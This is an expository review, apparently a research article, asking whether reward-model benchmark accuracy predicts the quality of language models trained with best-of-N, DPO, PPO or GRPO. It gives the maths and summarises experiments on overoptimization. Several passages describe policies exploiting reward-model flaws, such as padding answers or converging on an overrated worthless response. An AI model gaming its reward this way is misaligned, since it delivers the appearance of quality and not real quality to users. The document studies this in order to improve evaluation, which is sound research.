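# Do reward-model benchmark scores predict the quality of the trained model when the training pipeline changes?

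## Reward models, their benchmarks and the training they feed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model to give answers that people judge to be good. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, but people can usually tell which of two answers they like better, and RLHF turns those comparisons into a training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

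A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how good the response is. The policy is the language model being trained, and the starting policy is its state before a given stage of training. The policy and the reward model each begin as a copy of an existing model, called the base model, and their base models may differ. The pipeline is the whole set-up, which includes the starting policy, prompts, preference data, algorithm, hyperparameters and choice of checkpoint.

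Developers can download many different reward models and need a way to choose among them. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, say that a reward model is good if it leads to a good policy. They also call testing this directly prohibitively expensive, since every candidate requires its own training run and evaluation. Benchmarks instead test each reward model on a fixed set of questions, which it can get through quickly. They are useful only if they rank reward models in a similar order to the one that full training runs would produce.

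### Fitting a reward model to preferences

The training data consist of prompts, each with a chosen response and a rejected one. To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small linear layer that reads the network's internal state at the last token of the response and outputs one score. They then fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that a judge picks item $i$ over item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, gives

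$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

with $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the responses. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over the data.

Suppose a reward model scores one answer 2.0 and another 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the predicted chance that an annotator picks the first answer is 82%. If the annotator did pick it, the loss on this pair is 0.20. If the annotator picked the other one, the loss is 1.70, and the update raises the second score relative to the first.

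Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the result of this calculation, so a score of 2.0 means little by itself. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove more generally that two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same best policy under the training objective given below. But doubling the scores raises the 82% to 95%, even though the order of the two answers stays the same.

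### How a benchmark scores a reward model

Before 2024, developers mostly tested reward models on held-out data from earlier RLHF projects. Annotators disagreed so often that accuracy on this data tops out somewhere between 60 and 70%. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first dedicated benchmark for reward models. It uses pairs in which one response is worse for a checkable reason, such as a bug in the code or a wrong fact.

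RewardBench has 2,985 such pairs in four sections: Chat (358), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431). In Chat Hard, many of the rejected responses look polished but answer a slightly different question from the one in the prompt. The reward model scores the two responses in a pair separately, and the pair counts as a win if the chosen response gets the higher score. Accuracy is the share of wins, so random scoring would give 50%. The overall figure is a weighted average of the sections, with a set of older preference data at half weight.

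That average hides large differences between sections. The top entry in the paper, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 89.0 overall, with 96.9 on Chat and 76.8 on Chat Hard. Ai2's *RewardBench* announcement listed Starling-RM-7B-alpha among the five best models at launch, but in the paper it scored 45.8 on Chat Hard, which is worse than guessing. Weighting the sections differently would change the ranking, and the paper had no training results from which to work out the right weights.

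The paper's conclusion calls correlating the scores with usefulness in RLHF "a crucial next step" and mentions that experiments with best-of-N sampling and PPO (both explained below) were under way. Ai2, the institute where most of the authors worked, also listed this as work still to be done in its announcement.

Later benchmarks often include more than two responses per item. Most items in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) have one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model has to score the correct one above all three. Random scoring succeeds on 25% of these items, compared with 50% of pairwise items. This leaves more room between guessing and a strong result, but it also means that best-of-four and pairwise percentages are not directly comparable.

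### Four ways to use a reward model

**Best-of-N** sampling is the simplest use of a reward model and involves no training. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This is close to what a best-of-four benchmark measures, except that in best-of-N the candidates all come from one model and may all be right or all be wrong. Raising N makes the pool more likely to contain a correct answer but also, as Frick and colleagues point out, more likely to contain a response that exploits a flaw in the reward model.

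In **rejection sampling**, developers make the same selection and then train on it. They generate several responses for each prompt in a large set, score them with the reward model, keep the best, and fine-tune the policy on those with the ordinary loss for imitating text. The policy gets no direct information about the rejected responses.

**PPO and GRPO.** In reinforcement learning proper, the reward model stays in the loop throughout. Training repeats these steps, often for thousands of batches:

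1. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each response.
3. A frozen copy of the starting policy, the reference model, computes its own probability for each response, and the training code lowers the reward where the policy has moved away from it.
4. The algorithm works out how much better or worse each response did than expected (its advantage) and adjusts the policy to make the better ones more probable and the worse ones less so.

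The deduction in step 3 is the KL penalty. In full, the training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, and KL the Kullback-Leibler divergence: the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away, in units of reward. At β = 0.05, a response whose log-probability is 10 higher under the policy than under the reference model loses 0.5 from its score. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying this price. A reward model is only accurate on responses resembling those it learned from, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

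Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) takes a few gradient steps on each batch before collecting a new one, so the policy soon differs from the version that generated the responses. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) handles this using the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. The objective removes any incentive to push this ratio outside a narrow band around 1, which keeps a single batch from changing the policy too much. PPO also trains another network, the value function, to estimate the remaining reward at every token, and computes advantages relative to that estimate.

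Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use the value function. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the others'. If four responses score 2.0, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.0, the group average is 0.5, so training makes the first response more likely and the last less likely, while the middle two contribute little. Lambert notes that GRPO usually adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term, whereas PPO subtracts it from the reward.

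**Labelling pairs for DPO.** Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) starts from the same objective and avoids the loop. The objective has a known solution, in which the best policy is the reference model reweighted by the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

For the two answers above, with scores 1.5 apart, the odds between them shift by a factor of about 4.5 if β is 1 and about 20 if β is 0.5. (Doubling every score would do exactly what halving β does, and a benchmark that records accuracy could not detect it.) Rafailov and colleagues turn the equation round so that it expresses the reward through the policy, put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula, and get a loss that contains no separate reward model:

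$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected response. Minimising it makes chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones.

In the original DPO method, people label the preference pairs. Many developers use a reward model instead. They sample several responses per prompt, score them, take a high-scoring one as chosen and a low-scoring one as rejected, and train on these pairs with DPO. The reward model is used only before training begins. The loss depends on which response was chosen but not on the size of the score gap, though the developer may have used the gap to decide which pairs to keep.

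The same reward model can select, filter or label responses, or provide reward continuously during training. In the first three roles, as described here, it scores responses from a fixed model. In PPO and GRPO, it scores responses from a policy that its earlier scores have changed, and no fixed set of benchmark responses can reproduce that change.

### What a downstream correlation measures

To check a benchmark against training, researchers score a set of reward models on it. They then train one policy with each reward model (or run best-of-N with it) and measure the quality of the output, called downstream performance. The downstream correlation measures how closely benchmark scores and downstream performance are related across the reward models.

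Pearson's correlation measures how near the points lie to a straight line:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

where $a_i$ is the benchmark score of reward model $i$, $b_i$ the quality of its policy, and the bars mark averages. It runs from −1 to 1. Rank correlation uses only the order of the points. Spearman's version applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. Kendall's version counts the pairs of reward models that both axes put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs. For a developer who only wants to pick the best reward model, order is arguably what matters.

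All of these coefficients can change a lot with the addition or removal of one reward model when there are only a few. Take four invented reward models with benchmark scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90, whose policies score 50, 58, 60 and 59 on some set of tests. Pearson's correlation is 0.82, Spearman's 0.80 and Kendall's 0.67, so the benchmark looks useful. Without the weakest reward model, Pearson's and Spearman's correlations both drop to 0.50. Most of the apparent predictive power came from identifying a reward model that no developer would have considered. The coefficients also don't measure how much the policies differ in quality. The best and worst of the remaining three policies are two points apart, but a correlation of 1 is possible even with a gap of a tenth of a point.

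Each comparison of a reward model's benchmark score with the quality of the trained policy requires a training run, so researchers cannot repeat it for every pipeline. They hold most of the pipeline fixed and search over some of the rest. Frick and colleagues trained policies from one base model with DPO and had human voters judge them. Malik and colleagues ran PPO from one starting policy with seventeen reward models, and for each they reported the best checkpoint found across several hyperparameter settings. This search gives every reward model a fair chance, but the reported quality is a best case that a developer with the budget for a single run may not reach.

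The people who use the benchmark then change nearly everything that the researchers held constant. They start from a different policy, use different prompts and set their own β, and they may replace PPO with GRPO or run a round of DPO before reinforcement learning. Much of this could be harmless. If a new pipeline raised the quality of every policy by five points, all the correlations would stay the same. The prediction fails when a change helps policies trained with some reward models more than those trained with others. Testing for this requires varying both the reward model and the pipeline in the same experiment.

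## Theory: what each training algorithm takes from a reward model

Part of the answer follows from the algorithms, without any training runs. Each algorithm uses only some of the information in a reward model's scores, so changing the rest does not affect the trained model.

| Method | Add a constant to all scores for one prompt | Multiply all scores by c > 0 | Change the gaps but keep the order |
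|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| DPO on pairs that a reward model labels | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| KL-penalised optimum, which PPO works towards | No effect | Same as dividing β by c | Different result |
| GRPO with standard-deviation scaling | No effect | No effect | Different result, except in groups of two |

Accuracy also depends only on the order of the scores. Best-of-N and DPO labelling use only that order, but PPO and usually GRPO are affected by the gaps between scores, which accuracy does not measure.

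A small example shows how much the gaps can matter. A prompt has only three possible responses, of which C is the best, B the second best and A the worst. Two reward models score them as follows.

| | A | B | C | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the starting policy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Reward model 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 of 3 |
| Reward model 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 2 of 3 |

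A benchmark made of these three pairs would give reward model 1 an accuracy of 100% and reward model 2 an accuracy of 67%.

### Best-of-N and DPO labelling use the order

Both reward models rank C highest, so best-of-N returns C whenever the policy samples it. With four samples, this happens 59% of the time. The results differ only when the samples include both A and B but not C. Reward model 1 then selects B, and reward model 2 selects A. Best-of-four therefore returns A, the worst response, 6% of the time with reward model 1 and 40% of the time with reward model 2.

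Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, because it picks the truly best response in every sample.

The result is similar for DPO labelling. If a developer uses each reward model to label all three pairs, both models rank C above A and B, and they order only A and B differently. The gap between B and C is 0.1 under reward model 1 and 3 under reward model 2, but the DPO loss for this pair is the same under both.

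### PPO also uses the size of the scores

The KL-penalised optimum multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales the results to sum to 1. At β = 0.5, reward model 1 multiplies C's probability by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, and reward model 2 multiplies it by $e^{4}$, or about 55. After rescaling, C has 26% of the probability under reward model 1 and 95% under reward model 2.

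This reverses the result for best-of-four. Reward model 2 now gives the better policy, whatever the exact quality of the three responses, because its policy produces the best response more often and the worst response less often. Its mistake about A and B has very little effect because its policy nearly always produces C.

Larger scores have the same effect as a smaller β, so reward model 1 would also bring C to 95% if its scores were 17 times larger, or if the developer lowered β from 0.5 to about 0.03. Most of the remaining 5% would then go to B, so the result would be slightly better than with reward model 2 at the original β. An experiment that uses the same β for every reward model therefore partly compares the size of their scores.

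Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the optimum unchanged. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove that it can still change PPO's updates from the same starting point. This happens because the value function has to learn the constant before its estimates are useful. DPO has no value function, and its updates stay the same.

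### GRPO rescales the scores for every prompt

In its standard form, GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

For a group containing A, B and C once each, the advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22 under reward model 1, and −0.27, −1.07 and 1.34 under reward model 2. C's advantage is almost the same under both, although the reward gap between C and A is ten times larger under reward model 2.

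The advantages preserve the relative gaps between rewards, so B is still halfway between the others under reward model 1 and at the bottom under reward model 2. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes more generally that this normalisation cancels only shifts and changes of scale, so a nonlinear change to the rewards still has an effect.

With groups of two, GRPO loses even the relative gaps between scores, because the higher-scoring response always gets +1 and the other −1. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that GRPO then optimises pairwise preferences. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also finds that only the sign of the difference remains. At this group size, GRPO takes the same information from a reward model as DPO labelling does, but from fresh samples.

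For very large groups, Vojnovic and Yun find that dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying β by it. At the start of training, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.08 under reward model 1 and 1.04 under reward model 2. A nominal β of 0.5 therefore acts like 0.04 for reward model 1 and 0.52 for reward model 2, so the reward model with the small scores gets a weaker penalty. Their equation also gives the policy where training would settle, ignoring PPO-style clipping. Solving it numerically for the example puts C at 86% with reward model 1 and 87% with reward model 2.

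| Probability of A / B / C, in % (rounded) | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50 / 30 / 20 | 50 / 30 / 20 |
| Best-of-four | 6 / 35 / 59 | 40 / 1 / 59 |
| KL-penalised optimum, β = 0.5 | 43 / 31 / 26 | 4 / 0 / 95 |
| GRPO with very large groups, β = 0.5 | 7 / 8 / 86 | 10 / 4 / 87 |

The two reward models' benchmark scores stay the same, but one model ranks higher under best-of-four, the other ranks higher under the KL-penalised objective, and the two are almost tied under GRPO.

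Rescaling can amplify noise in the scores. If all the responses in a group are equally good, any differences between their scores are errors, and the division stretches them to the same size as real differences. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dropping the division improved both quality and diversity when a Bradley-Terry reward model supplied the scores, but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. Some versions of GRPO, including one described in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), omit the division, so the scale of the scores matters again, as it does in PPO.

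Normalisation in PPO code can remove the effect of the reward model's scale, depending on where it comes in the calculation. Wu and colleagues list reward normalisation, reward scaling and advantage normalisation among the implementation choices that affect PPO's stability. If the code divides the reward model's scores by their standard deviation before it subtracts the KL penalty, multiplying the scores by $c$ has no effect. If it instead normalises the advantages after subtracting the penalty, it rescales the reward and the penalty together, so the balance between them still depends on $c/\beta$. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves for reinforcement learning in general that normalised returns do not change when the whole reward is shifted or multiplied by a positive constant. In PPO, the whole reward would include the penalty.

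When a prompt's scores are close together, normalising across a batch of many prompts keeps its advantages small, whereas GRPO enlarges them. Two developers who both report using PPO may therefore be using different parts of the same reward model's scores.

### Low reward variance slows training

The optimum describes where training would end up if it ran for long enough, but real runs stop much earlier. Razin and colleagues ask how long a policy takes to improve by a given amount. Their answer depends on the reward variance, which for a prompt $x$ and policy π is

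$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big(r(x,y)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\,r(x,y')\Big)^2$$

Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses. Over the starting policy's responses, reward model 1 has a mean score of 0.07 and a variance of about 0.006, while reward model 2 has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 1.09.

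The link to speed is easiest to see in a policy that stores a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each response. At the start of training, plain policy gradient changes each logit at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage. For C, this rate is 0.2 × 0.13 = 0.026 under reward model 1 and 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38 under reward model 2, about fifteen times faster. When all the likely responses score about the same, their advantages are near zero and the policy hardly changes.

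Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for models that generate text token by token. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time until the average reward on some prompt has risen by γ. Then

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{\min\{1-e^{-\gamma/9},\;1-e^{-7/(3\beta)}\}}{8L^2J^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{1/3}}$$

where $L$ is the maximum response length, $J$ measures how strongly the network's outputs react to changes in its parameters, and the average runs over the training prompts under the starting policy. The bound holds both for the reward model's own score and for the true reward. Accuracy doesn't appear in it, so a perfectly accurate reward model with almost no variance still trains the policy very slowly.

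The proof starts from an earlier result that low reward variance makes the gradient small. A small gradient can still grow quickly, so Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives of the objective are small, which rules out a rapid increase. The parameters, and therefore the policy's average reward, can change only slowly.

Their next theorem shows that, for any starting policy and almost any two accuracy levels, there is a reward model at one level that takes arbitrarily long to improve the true reward and a reward model at the other level that improves it quickly. In the extreme case, the slow reward model ranks every pair correctly but gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write. The fast one scores a single good response far above all others and ranks every pair among the others incorrectly, so its accuracy is at most $2/n$ when there are $n$ possible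 responses. The time it needs is proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is the starting policy's probability of that good response, so it is fast only if the policy already produces the response reasonably often.

### The best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on the starting policy, so it can change even when the scores don't. If the starting policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01, the variance falls from 1.09 to 0.29 for reward model 2 and from 0.006 to 0.003 for reward model 1. The policy almost never writes C, so C's high score adds little to the variance. The accuracy of both reward models stays the same.

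This can change which reward model is better. Add a reward model 3 that scores the responses 0, 1.5 and 1.6, and suppose that their true rewards are 0, 0.9 and 1. With the original policy, reward model 2 has the higher variance, at 1.09 against 0.59. With the new policy, reward model 3 does, at 0.54 against 0.29. At β = 0.5, the KL-penalised optimum reaches these average true rewards:

| Starting probabilities of A / B / C | Reward model 2 | Reward model 3 |
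|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 / 0.39 / 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

A policy that often produces C benefits most from the reward model that picks out C, but a policy that rarely produces C does better with a reward model that also rewards B.

Razin and colleagues prove that such reversals can be arbitrarily large. They construct two reward models that each give a high score to a different good response and the same low score to everything else. They then take two groups of starting policies with equal average true reward. In each group, one of the two good responses has a reasonable probability and the other is extremely rare, and the likely response differs between the groups. Training is fast when the reward model favours the likely response, but can take arbitrarily long with the other reward model. Which reward model is better therefore depends on the group of starting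 policies.

These theorems show what can happen, but not how often it does. The two comparison theorems assume a policy with a separate logit for every response, which no language model has, and the cases where they prove training is fast require a small KL penalty. All the results assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, while real training estimates gradients from samples. The time bound guarantees slow training when variance is low, but doesn't guarantee fast training otherwise. The minimum time is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises it only tenfold. High variance can also be harmful, because a reward model that spreads its scores widely in the wrong order can move the policy quickly in the wrong direction.

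The objective in the theorem doesn't include GRPO's per-prompt division either. With that division, small score gaps produce advantages as large as big gaps do, and noise becomes the main danger. Multiplying all the scores by a constant has the same problem because it multiplies the variance by the square of the constant but also increases noise in the gradient estimates. Razin and colleagues say this rescaling didn't change the trends in their preliminary experiments. In their main experiments, they put all reward models on a common scale so that differences in variance would reflect how well each model separates responses. Training speed still tracked the variance.

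### Small average errors can cause large losses

A reward model can also be accurate and train the policy quickly, yet still lead to a bad result. Regret measures how much worse the resulting policy is, in true quality, than the best policy the true reward could have produced. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) express regret as a share of the range of true reward available within a given KL distance of the starting policy. They found that reward models of similar accuracy can lead to quite different regret.

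This happens because errors on rare responses barely affect an average, while training can make those responses common. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the starting policy writes one particular worthless response once per thousand samples. A reward model gives this response a 10 instead of its true reward of 0, but scores everything else exactly right. Its average error on the policy's responses is only 0.01. It also orders at least 99.8% of random pairs correctly, because only about 0.2% of pairs include the worthless response.

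At β = 0.5, the KL-penalised optimum multiplies the weight of that response by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The policy then produces the worthless response more than 99.99% of the time, while best-of-four with the same reward model returns it about 0.4% of the time.

A guarantee is possible when training can't raise the probability of any response too much. Write $\hat r$ for the reward model, $r^*$ for the true reward, and ε for the average size of the difference between them on the starting policy's responses. Let $\hat\pi$ be the KL-penalised optimum for $\hat r$ and $\pi^*$ the optimum for $r^*$. If neither reward varies by more than $R$ on a prompt, then, measured by the true KL-penalised objective,

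$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}|\hat r-r^*|+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}|\hat r-r^*|\;\le\;2\,e^{R/\beta}\,\varepsilon$$

Replacing the true reward with the reward model changes each policy's objective by at most that policy's average error. Since $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$ under the reward model, its shortfall under the true reward is at most the sum of their average errors. Neither policy gives any response more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times its starting probability, which gives the last step.

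With $R$ = 1, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, regret is at most 0.15. Lowering β to 0.05 raises this bound to nearly ten million, which guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The remedy for reward model 1 above therefore has a drawback, because a small β lets training use small differences between scores but also lets rare errors dominate.

For best-of-N, the same argument limits the loss of true reward to $2N\varepsilon$, because selecting from N samples can make a response at most N times as likely. With four samples and the same average error, the limit is 0.08. A reward model's average error is therefore a much better guide for best-of-four than for reinforcement learning with a weak penalty.

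This argument depends on ε being an average over the starting policy's responses, but a benchmark's prompts and responses come from elsewhere. If the benchmark has few or no responses of a kind that the policy often writes, a low error on the benchmark is weak evidence that ε is low.

Theorists use the term "coverage" for the corresponding requirement on the training data. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) assumes that the policy that collects the data has good coverage, so that the learned reward generalises to new prompts and responses and training on it can approximate the best policy. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) requires coverage only for policies within a limited KL distance of the reference model, because the KL penalty keeps the trained policy near it. This is a weaker requirement than covering every response that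 any policy might produce. Lowering β widens the region the policy can reach, so the developer needs a reward model that is reliable across the wider region.

Stopping training early also offers some protection. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that if a reward model is wrong only about responses the starting policy rarely generates, then for a limited training time the policy stays close to the one the true reward would have produced. For example, the worthless response above has a score of 10, but its logit rises slowly at first because its probability is only 0.001.

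However, the limit on the total probability of the wrongly scored responses shrinks exponentially with training time. Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1, the training time is 1 in the theorem's units, and the policy may differ by at most 0.01 in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any set of responses). The wrongly scored responses can then have a total probability of at most about one in two million. The proof also assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a simplified policy without a KL penalty.

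A developer can also keep collecting feedback during training, so that the reward model learns about the policy's new responses. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a regret bound for an algorithm of this kind without assuming coverage at the start. A developer who downloads a reward model and keeps it fixed during training doesn't have that guarantee.

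## Experiments in which the true reward is known or simulated

Only experiments can show how often a more accurate reward model trains a worse policy, and paying people to judge the output of dozens of training runs is expensive. Researchers therefore use a strong reward model, or a separate language model acting as judge, instead of human judges. They treat its score, usually called the gold reward, as the true quality of a response. The reward models under test, called proxies, approximate the gold reward.

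The gold model can score any response that a policy writes, so researchers can score responses easily and see where the proxies err. They can therefore test whether a proxy's agreement with the gold model predicts how highly the gold model will score a policy trained on that proxy, but not whether people would agree with that score. If the gold model and a proxy both overrate long answers, a policy that learns to pad its answers will appear successful.

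### Curves for best-of-N and PPO

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" model, which stood in for the true reward. It was the reward model behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with best-of-N and with PPO at a KL penalty of zero.

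The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell, which is overoptimization. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that these curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and β is not the KL coefficient. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. The PPO curve bends down more slowly and peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

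For PPO, a single α fitted proxies of every size, and only β differed. Taken literally, the formula then gives every proxy the same gold score at $d=1$, where the logarithm is zero, and the scores separate only as the policy moves further from its starting point. If that holds elsewhere, differences between reward models could appear in a long PPO run but not in a short one, and the same benchmark could correlate well with the results of one run and poorly with those of the other.

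Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than the 1.2-billion one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is weak evidence that results carry over to a larger policy, because it covers only two sizes of one model family with the same training. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early and gave no better gold score at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

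### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Gao and colleagues varied the size and training data of their proxies, and did not test whether accuracy on a benchmark predicts the outcome. Wen and colleagues did. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, but reversed a different share of the labels for each one. Every reward model then served in turn as the gold model for the other nine, which gives 90 combinations of gold and proxy. The outcome measure was the share of the possible improvement that the proxy delivered:

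$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}})-J(\pi_0)}$$

where $J$ is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, and the other two are the policies trained with the proxy and with the gold model itself under identical settings.

| Correlation of accuracy on RewardBench with the outcome | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
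| PPO | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

Accuracy predicted the outcome, and did so better for best-of-N than for PPO, as the theory would suggest. But it was a poor guide to which proxy would produce the best policy. Wen and colleagues took the rank of the policy trained with the most accurate proxy, and averaged 1 divided by that rank. The average would be 1 if that policy always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. For PPO, it was 0.52.

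These conditions also favoured the benchmark, because the policies were trained on the same RewardBench prompts used to measure accuracy, and the proxy reward models differed only in how many random labelling mistakes their training data contained.

The correlation fell when the prompts no longer matched. For best-of-N on mathematics prompts, accuracy on mathematics had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with the outcome, while accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts had correlations between 0.24 and 0.34. With PPO, the correlation was only 0.15 even when both accuracy and outcome were measured on mathematics. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO trains on all the categories together, so what the policy learns from one kind of prompt affects how it responds to the others. They also had GPT-4o paraphrase a growing share of the benchmark's prompts without changing their meaning.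 As that share grew, the best-of-N correlations barely changed, but the rank correlation for PPO fell steadily.

Taking the benchmark's responses from the policy itself made little difference in this experiment. With responses from Llama-3-8B, the model being trained, the correlation for PPO was 0.65, against 0.61 with RewardBench's original responses, and for best-of-N it fell from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the responses mattered more. The most predictive pairs set a middling response against a poor one for best-of-N, and a very good response against a middling one for PPO. This is presumably because PPO pushes the policy towards responses near the top of the range, where the reward model's mistakes about them then affect training. A set of pairs that predicts results well for one method may therefore do so less well for the other.

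The Spearman correlation also changed with the KL penalty coefficient, rising from 0.48 at 0 to 0.67 at 0.05, then falling to 0.63 at 0.10. However, the main experiment gave 0.61 with no penalty, so some of this variation may be noise.

### Why equal accuracy gave unequal policies

Wen and colleagues start from the simplest kind of error, in which the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise. Suppose that both are normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_*^2$ for the gold score and $\sigma_z^2$ for the noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, in proportion to the two variances:

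$$\frac{\text{gold reward gained}}{\text{proxy reward gained}}=\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma_*^2+\sigma_z^2}=\cos^2\big(\pi(1-\text{accuracy})\big)$$

Wen and colleagues calculate the link to accuracy numerically, but under their assumptions it simplifies to the cosine on the right. With a reward model that is 75% accurate, half of the apparent gain is real, and with one that is 90% accurate, about 90% is. If all errors were of this kind, accuracy would be all a developer needed to know.

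The best-of-N results deviated from this line. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell for any proxy as N grew. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly all of them, even though the accuracies were similar. As Gao and colleagues had pointed out, independent normal noise can shrink a gain but can't turn it into a loss, so a falling gold score means the errors have another pattern, such as the rare but huge overrating in the earlier example.

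Wen and colleagues also compared two groups of reward models. Those in the first group differed in size but were trained on the same data, while those in the second were trained on different amounts of data. Accuracy predicted the best-of-N results considerably less well in the second group. This test comes closer to a developer's real choice, because reward models available for download usually differ in both size and amount of training data.

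### The accuracy paradox

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. Their policies were T5-small, T5-base and T5-large, older text-to-text models with at most 770 million parameters. The task was to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They trained separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, each built on Longformer, a network for long documents, and saved copies at many stages of training. They then trained the policies with PPO, using these copies as the reward models, and scored the answers with three other reward models.

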